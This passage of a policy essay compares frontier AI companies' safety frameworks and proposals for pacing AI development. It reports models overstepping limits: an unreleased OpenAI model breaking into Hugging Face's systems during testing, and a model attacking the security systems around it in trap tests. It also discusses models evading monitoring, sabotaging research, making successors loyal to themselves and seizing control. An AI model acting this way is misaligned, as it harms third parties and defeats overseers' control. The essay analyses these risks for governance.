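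In August 2026 the company had to apply that rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 it determined that its new model, Astra, might have reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser. The attack took control of the computer when someone opened a web page.

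OpenAI then required its safeguards to stop people from using Astra for serious attacks and to catch Astra if it did something harmful that nobody had asked for. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

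On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. The company released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, devote a lot of computing power to monitoring and release the model with restrictions. But OpenAI wrote the safeguard standard in less than four weeks, after the model already existed, and then judged for itself that it had met the standard. It did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. In the meantime, it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that for most of this period it only suspected that Astra was Critical, but it still applied its promise to halt development less strictly than the wording suggests.

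The other, more troubling reason for the pause is that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not rated that model Critical, since Astra was the first to receive that label. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that switch on at a capability threshold give no protection if the company wrongly judges a model to be below it.

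OpenAI had more time to prepare safeguards for biology. It says it outlined stronger safeguards, testing and security controls in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, which is closer to how the method is supposed to work.

### How four companies' frameworks differ

Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page (2026) in December. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. Meta's framework is the second version. The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* discussed here is the September 2025 revision.

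| Company | Main risks covered | Use inside the company | If safeguards are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Risk reports cover internal models that are significantly riskier than those already analysed | Must delay only in certain competitive situations, but would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
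| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Some safeguards at High, and safeguards throughout development at Critical | No release at High, and no further development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Safety case reviews before large-scale internal use of models that reach advanced AI research levels | General release waits until a company governance body accepts the safety case |
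| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Regular assessments of internal use, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | No release at High, and development continues at Critical only if risk is acceptable |

The four frameworks' lists of risks overlap a good deal but have some surprising gaps. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, even though one of its models found more than ten thousand serious software flaws. Anthropic says its policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other concerns elsewhere. Meta includes large-scale scams, which the other three do not list as a separate threshold.

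Internal use matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. It might sabotage the training of the next model, or attack another company during a test, as happened with Hugging Face. A rule that applies only at release would not cover either case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so the company has gone further in covering models before release than the 2025 text required.

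The biggest difference is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back when its safeguards are late, regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if one careful developer stops and the rest go on, the least careful will set the pace. Its present policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delay a highly capable model (one past its threshold for automated AI research) if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The usual case may well be that several companies are close together and at least one is careless, and then neither commitment would apply.

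OpenAI's text is firmer, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Meta promises to restrict access to a Critical model's trained parameters only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It does not apply this qualification to models at the lower High level.

The companies also set similar-sounding thresholds at different levels. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if AI progress doubles in speed, AI's own contribution is a plausible cause, and further acceleration is likely. For OpenAI, one sign of Critical self-improvement is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The baselines differ, but a threefold acceleration would probably meet Anthropic's threshold and fall short of OpenAI's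 sign. OpenAI would have to stop if it reached Critical, whereas Anthropic would have to provide stronger monitoring, security research and an outside review if it reached its threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers the company's expected rate of progress as well as what a particular model can do. Anthropic deserves credit for counting a forecast as enough, but passing the threshold does not by itself require the company to slow down.

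### The AI-45° Law

In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also called SafeWork-F1. It follows a more demanding principle, the "AI-45° Law", which researchers at the Shanghai laboratory had proposed in 2024 in *Towards AI-45° Law*. Under this principle, each gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety, so that AI development follows the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety.

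The framework also uses thresholds, with red lines marking intolerable risk and yellow lines giving early warning. A model below the yellow line needs only routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, its developers should suspend development or deployment.

The law has an obvious problem, which is that capability and safety have no common unit. If capability is measured in hours of work and safety as the percentage of attacks blocked, changing the scale of either axis changes which developments count as balanced. Carlsmith's terms can solve this. If safety is measured by the most capable system a developer could handle safely, both axes use the same scale. The diagonal is then the line where the safety range exactly reaches the capability frontier, and under the law, developers should not let the frontier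 exceed the safety range.

Read this way, the AI-45° Law calls for safeguards to improve steadily between thresholds, which would leave less to do in a hurry when a threshold is close. Under an ordinary threshold policy, a company can let capability grow a long way without improving its safeguards, as long as it does not reach the next threshold. The law would be hard to enforce, though, because nobody can measure the safety range precisely.

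### How much the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, carried out the most detailed comparison. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The researchers scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations, their reasons and suggestions for improvement.

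Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could score much higher by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would have given 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

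Most frameworks scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, usually because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without measurable definitions, companies can't work out proper pairs of risk and control indicators. Protections against loss of control were also weak, and often amounted to a list of research topics.

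These scores are harsh in some ways. The researchers compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents, and they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. But they mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, which could make the scores too generous. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The new version might gain points for its risk reports and outside reviews but lose some for no longer listing in advance the controls that future models will need.

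Anthropic says it made that last change because it found such lists too rigid. It now prefers to state what a developer must be able to argue, for example that its models, whether used or stolen, will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has a point, since a list of controls from 2023 would probably fit the models of 2026 badly. But outsiders can check whether a company has installed a particular control much more easily than they can judge whether its argument is strong. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. That matters more now that laws in California and the European Union refer to these frameworks.

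### What thresholds miss

Many harms are too small or too gradual to trigger the safeguards in frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost ten billion dollars would fall well short. OpenAI and Meta both say they deal with lesser harms in other ways.

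A risk also has to be measurable before OpenAI will give it a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this limits the framework to specific, named things that might go wrong. OpenAI partly addresses this with "research categories", which it studies without giving them full thresholds. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its tendency to deliberately underperform on tests. The risks that are hardest to measure still get the weakest commitments.

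Separate thresholds for each capability can also miss the risk from combining them. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an unaided attacker has an independent 20% chance of completing each one. The whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds 21.6% of the time, 27 times as often. A company that tested each skill separately would see only a threefold improvement in each, and might judge each one tolerable.

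Some frameworks account for this. Meta tries to test whole routes to a harmful outcome. OpenAI warns that a model good at both hacking and working independently for long stretches might get around the company's monitoring, and so interfere with its ability to track every other risk. Combinations that involve several companies' models are much harder to test for, since no single developer has access to all of them. The danger from a model can also grow after release if users find better tools for it or new ways past its safeguards.

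Fast growth creates a different problem, because models can pass more than one threshold between tests. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and has set thresholds at 10-hour and 100-hour tasks. If capability doubles every six weeks, it grows sixteenfold between tests. A company whose best model managed 9-hour tasks at one test would have one that managed 144-hour tasks at the next, and would need two sets of safeguards at once. The second set might depend on experience with the first, which the company would not have had time to gain.

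Testing every new model helps unless a single model makes the whole jump in capability, or the tests take longer than the time between models. One of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios is that new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them.

The threshold for automated AI research differs from the others because, as Anthropic notes, passing it could make all the other threats in its table develop very quickly. Any safety margin based on the old growth rate would then be too small, including those for biology and cyberattacks, even if no model had yet come near those thresholds. The company would have to test more often, build safeguards sooner or slow its research, since stronger filters would not fix the problem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap acknowledges that policies against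 deploying dangerous models may also need to cover the pace of development.

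## Pacing: slowing capability growth so that safeguards can catch up

When a safeguard is going to be late, a company can speed up work on it or hold back the model. Frontier safety frameworks rely mostly on speeding up the safeguard, with holding back the model as a fallback. Advocates of pacing would slow capability growth more routinely so that fewer safeguards are late. In the lead-time example, this means lengthening the doubling time *D* without changing *L*, the number of months a safeguard takes to build.

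### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist yet.

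The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a slowdown. Their request is close to what Carlsmith calls building the brakes, and people who disagree about when to slow down could all sign it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added a comment that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

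Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should actually slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei took this as a warning to every frontier company, since a more capable group of equally misaligned models could have done catastrophic damage.

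People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because there was no good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models do show what can go wrong, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

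This argument is convincing for alignment research, which needs models worth studying, but less so for other protections. Nobody needed a 2026 model to start replacing hospital computers or designing ways to verify an international agreement. Amodei could correctly answer that people were free to do those things in 2023 without slowing anything, though mostly they didn't. Another problem is that if time is more useful when the models are better, there will always be some reason to wait for the next model before slowing down.

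Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines possible legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The government could block releases, as well as training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and would not let companies escape liability for harm merely by complying with it.

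Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. The belief matters because if careful engineering and moderate caution are not enough, slowing the same process somewhat may not be enough either.

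### What people mean by pacing

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, supports preparing to pace but complains that "no one knows what that means". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) points out that the confusion lets opponents accuse advocates of wanting things they don't want, and lets advocates claim benefits that their preferred measure would not deliver. Leicht expects that politicians will try to slow AI sooner or later, and that if nobody has worked out a good method by then, they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or two or banning new models.

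Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. A government could slow AI development without setting any safety standards, to give defenders and lawmakers time to react. It could also set strict standards and let any company that met them develop AI as fast as it liked. Leicht even thinks technology enthusiasts might prefer pacing, since AI that advances faster than institutions can adapt is the most likely cause of a government takeover of the industry.

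People use "pacing" to mean different things. Amodei's version allows progress that "will still seem fast", while some others who use the word want to stop capability research for as long as they can. By late 2026, however, several detailed proposals existed. Leicht sorts the options into input limits, which reduce the resources that go into AI development; speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time; and safety gates, which companies must pass before going further. Leicht would use all three in sequence.

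### Limiting the computing power for capability research

Companies need enormous computing power to develop new models, so one way to slow them is to limit how much of it they use for development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier* about a week after the employees' letter. It proposes that companies first use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which amounts to a temporary pause in development. They would then use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would still earn money from their existing models.

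Outside auditors with extensive access to each company would check these shares, with help from whistleblowers. The auditors would have to watch for several workarounds. A company could sell access to its models to a partner, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back, so the computing would be recorded as serving a customer. The company could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

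The 25% for safety is harder to enforce, because a lot of research makes a model both safer and more capable, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. The Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for it alone while its competitors got the benefit, so it would have little reason to try. But if researchers expect their code to become public, the company may keep them away from its best models, which would make the safety work less useful. The Project would allow some redactions and start the share at about 5%, raising it to 25% only once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability research.

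In November, two of the Project's researchers proposed a simpler limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). They would cap capability research at 15% of a company's computing and rely on audited disclosures. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what kind of chip. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

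Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to disguise capability research as safety research, but it also means some valuable safety work has to compete for the 15%. They admit they can't define the boundary precisely. A company could still hide chips from the log or report them as idle, so auditors need to know how many chips it has before they can trust the percentages. Larsen and Dean think nearly every kind of pacing needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise follow the rules on some of its chips and ignore them on the rest.

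A percentage cap also allows more capability research as a company's computing grows. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, capability research takes 64% of the computing. Suppose a company like this accepts the 15% cap and then quadruples its total computing. It can then use computing equal to 60% of its original total for capability research, almost as much as before the cap. A limit based on a company's computing in a particular year would avoid this, but companies would resist it more.

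Both kinds of cap leave researchers less computing to experiment with, but neither stops them from finding more efficient methods. Both also avoid a problem with older rules based only on how much computing went into training a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the first and largest stage, accounted for 90–99% of training computation. Developers now get much of their progress from other techniques, including synthetic data and later training in reasoning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that lawmakers were relying on an assumption that was starting to fail. Larsen and Dean's cap covers these techniques as well as pretraining.

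### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company that trains a significantly more capable model could use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's comparison with "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away.

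Research continues during the wait, because the company's staff use the best model that has already finished its own wait. How much the wait slows them depends on how far that model lags behind the newest one. If capability doubles every four months, the newest model is about 1.7 times as capable as one three months older. If capability doubles every month, it is 8 times as capable. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the wait would itself slow the doubling, but a waiting period would still have a large effect only when progress is fast.

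Under this rule, a company must wait before its researchers can use a new model to build the next one. The AI Futures Project prefers a wait of around nine months. It points out that someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development can accept the rule, since on that view it has very little downside. The Project also likes that the public would probably get each new model before the company's researchers could use it for this work. The wait would also delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

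To enforce the rule, auditors would have to judge whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The Project thinks they could learn to do this. The exceptions are a bigger problem. Companies should be able to test a new model, use it for monitoring and do safety research with it, but they could use each exception to justify work that also improves capabilities. The Project would drop the exceptions if companies abused them.

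A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Suppose "significantly more capable" means at least 50% better than the previous model. A company that trained three models, each 20% better than the last, would end up with one 73% better than the model it started from, without ever having to wait. Regulators can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its waiting period.

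Much of the criticism is that the proposed waits are too short. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes the idea but wants a wait even longer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the driver has to stop.

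### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limiting the models themselves based on their perplexity, which measures how well they predict text they have not seen before. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, for which lower is also better.

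In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, and that most other techniques harness what it has learned. Developers could therefore agree on what Pachocki calls "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

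Perplexity is a single number that a company can measure before it teaches the model to write code or carry out tasks, which gives some early warning. It also captures improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power for this reason.

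Comparing companies is difficult, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code. Another company would get a different figure on different text, and if OpenAI shared its test set, some of it might end up in a competitor's training data. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and three others listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026): perplexity doesn't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

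Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's openness and shares Anthropic's figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the details.

First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

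Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. For example, Larsen and colleagues describe an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be very bad at predicting ordinary text containing that letter, so its high perplexity would make it look weaker than it is.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another concern from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

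Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue if perplexity were frozen. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true at the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, and the slowdown could be smaller there, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put all their effort into the later stages of training.

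Kaplan's first objection is weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which includes "other measurements" as well. Kaplan would add measurements of overall capability after training, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would combine them with Amodei's waiting period. Cheating is a more serious problem, because an auditor might find it hard to tell whether a company had changed its training data for good reasons or to make its loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing and could form part of a good system, but that other forms of pacing would work better.

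### A monthly risk ceiling

Computing power, waiting time and perplexity are proxies for danger. The AI Futures Project has also proposed limiting the danger directly. The government would appoint several outside risk assessors with employee-level access to each company. They would estimate how likely the company's work was to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a ceiling on the weighted average of their estimates. The Project gives 1% per company per month as an example.

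That may sound low, but it adds up. If each of *k* companies runs a monthly risk *p* for *n* months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*kn*).

If three companies each run a 1% risk per month for 17 months, the total risk is about 40% (1 − 0.99^51). The Project chose its ceiling with a total of that size in mind. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything in a year and a half, with a 75% chance that AI systems would irreversibly take control. It thinks the US could reduce that chance to around 40% and still stay ahead of China.

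| Ceiling per company per month | Companies | Months | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 17 | 40% |
| 1% | 3 | 30 | 60% |
| 1% | 6 | 17 | 64% |
| 0.57% | 3 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.02% | 3 | 17 | 1% |

The second row shows how pacing could increase the total risk. If pacing stretches the dangerous period from 17 months to 30 and companies stay at the risk ceiling throughout, the total risk rises from 40% to 60%. The monthly ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57% to offset the extra time. It would make more sense to limit the total risk for the whole period and derive the monthly ceiling from that limit. The calculation treats the companies' risks as independent. If they all made the same mistake at the same time, the total would be somewhat lower.

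The Project recognises that its risk ceiling of 1% a month is "enormously high". US aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. The Project's ceiling is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for a far worse event. The Project proposes this number because it doubts that the US alone could get the risk much lower.

A risk ceiling would reward companies for anything that made them safer. They might agree to share a less efficient but safer kind of model, for instance, because it would lower everyone's estimates. But nobody can measure the risk. Assessors might reasonably disagree about whether a company's monthly risk was 0.1% or 5%, and companies would press them to choose the lower figure. The outside assessment METR already carries out includes no numerical estimate of risk.

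### The dispute over safety cases

Pacing based on safety cases does not require an exact number. Instead, a company has to show good reasons for thinking that a new model is safe, and that people can keep it under control, before putting it to use. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei favours a similar approach, in which the government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Companies already write safety cases under their own frameworks, but each company decides for itself whether its case is good enough.

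The AI Futures Project initially saw several advantages in safety cases over a constant limit on computing. A constant limit gives most of the extra time early on, when models are fairly weak. Safety cases would slow companies most when the models were most dangerous, which is also when the models could help most with safety research. They also allow a more precise response. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company needs to stop using that model, and auditors could insist on it. Slowing research by half would do little to address the problem.

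By November, one of the Project's researchers was arguing against relying on this method for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. There are also dangers besides model releases. For example, spies could steal a company's methods before it had built anything that its auditors would want to block. Other companies and countries may also not believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows that the company is serious.

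Some of these problems come from a narrow version of the idea. Amodei would require risk assessments, including of security, whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Auditors could therefore object well before release, for example because a model is poorly protected against theft. They could also demand a safety case at a capability level somewhat below the dangerous one, though that margin could be too small if capability growth suddenly accelerated. The warning thresholds in companies' own frameworks could fail in the same way.

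Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to give in, and companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also make it easier for a regulator to favour one company over another.

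A defender could reply that if no convincing safety case exists, the auditors should say no, and that the resulting pause is what the rule is for. This works only if the auditors are willing to say no month after month, with billions of dollars at stake and no agreed standard to point to. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether auditing institutions can withstand that pressure. Someone who trusts them to do so will see the lack of good safety cases as a reason for strictness, while Westover expects companies to use it to get around the rule.

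Westover also lists the opposite danger, that auditors might hold companies back for too long, which could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary get ahead. Auditors could make either error when nobody can say what a good case looks like. Lifland, writing for the same group a day later, accepts that arguments over such judgements are unavoidable, but still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

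The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Westover would begin with crude limits, such as a six-month waiting period or a cap on computing for research, and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment. The Project's earlier paper also described risk-based rules as ideal but as needing the most preparation. It seems sensible to start with rules that auditors can check by counting chips and looking at dates, provided that someone does the work needed to replace them.

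### Pacing as reallocation

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours faster innovation, examined the employees' letter and was more cautious. It found good evidence that companies are rapidly automating AI research, but much less evidence of how far this will speed up capability growth. Anthropic's own tests suggested faster growth with its recent Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. OpenAI's perplexity figures, published in November, have since strengthened the case that growth has sped up.

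The Institute thinks this justifies preparing to slow capability growth. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff away from that research. Some of these resources would go to diffusion (getting existing AI into wider use and building new applications), and the rest to making models safer or society more resilient.

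This is the mildest version of pacing. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, and the Institute argues that innovation as a whole need not slow down. In a shorter account of the same work, Fist and Khan suggest that thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise. If-then commitments offer the same kind of compromise.

The Institute gives five criteria for policies that governments could adopt now. A policy should:

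1. focus on serious and irreversible harms;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. be worth having even if the feared risks never appear;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage; and
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

These criteria also help in evaluating the other proposals. A minimum share of computing for customers does well on the second, because it pushes companies to serve the models they already have. Waiting periods do well on it too, since they still let companies release models. A cap on perplexity does badly on the first, because it would block a harmless model that was very good at predicting text. Safety cases and risk ceilings are aimed most directly at serious harm, but they do worst on the fifth because they depend so much on the assessors' judgement, and a government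 that disliked a company could reject its safety case much more easily than it could falsify a count of its chips.

The Institute then recommends 23 preparatory measures, few of which would slow capability growth. They include a data centre built so that outsiders can verify how its owners use it, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Others would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and disease, or extend America's lead in AI.

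A reader of Fist and Khan's article asked whether extending that lead contradicts the rest, since it seems to mean advancing capabilities. It mostly doesn't, because several measures restrict rivals' access to chips and chip-making equipment or make American models harder to steal or copy. But the Institute also wants the US to build more data centres and power supplies, and capability research could use that computing power until it reached a threshold for stopping. The Institute has not yet said where the thresholds should be.

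## Resilience: preparing society for capabilities that will spread

Pacing slows the few companies that build the most capable models, but it does little about capabilities that already exist, which keep getting cheaper and reaching more developers. Advocates of resilience plan for the time when almost anyone can use a given capability, and try to reduce the harm it can do by then.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of how capabilities spread. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 needed. A rule that restricts every model above a fixed level of ability therefore covers more people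 each year, and might eventually have to cover private individuals.

Safeguards inside the models don't solve this, because some developers leave them out and users can strip them from open-weight models. Safeguards that do work also hinder legitimate users, such as students and medical researchers when a filter blocks virology questions. Bernardi and colleagues still want developers to use safeguards, but they think society also needs protections that work when those safeguards fail.

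### From a capability to its harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to more users (diffusion), somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects ("impact"). Filters and pacing act on the first two steps. Adaptation, as they call it, acts on the other three, without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

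Society can adapt through avoidance, which makes dangerous use harder or less attractive; defence, which makes dangerous use less likely to cause the initial harm; or remedy, which limits the damage afterwards.

One of their cases is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. States have already used cyberattacks to cut off power in Ukrainian cities, without help from AI. A terrorist group may be more willing to do this because it has less to fear from retaliation. The dangerous use is the hacking, the initial harm is the blackout, and the impact includes any deaths that follow.

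Avoidance would mean discouraging the group or catching it early. Governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and could get better at spotting intruders in infrastructure networks. Defence would mean preparing for the group to attack anyway. Power companies could use AI to find and patch their own flaws first, and share warnings so that an attack on one company alerts the rest. Remedy would mean dealing with a blackout if the attack succeeds. Hospitals would need backup power, engineers would need to have practised restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme could spread the cost.

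A simple formula shows why it helps to do all of this at once:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

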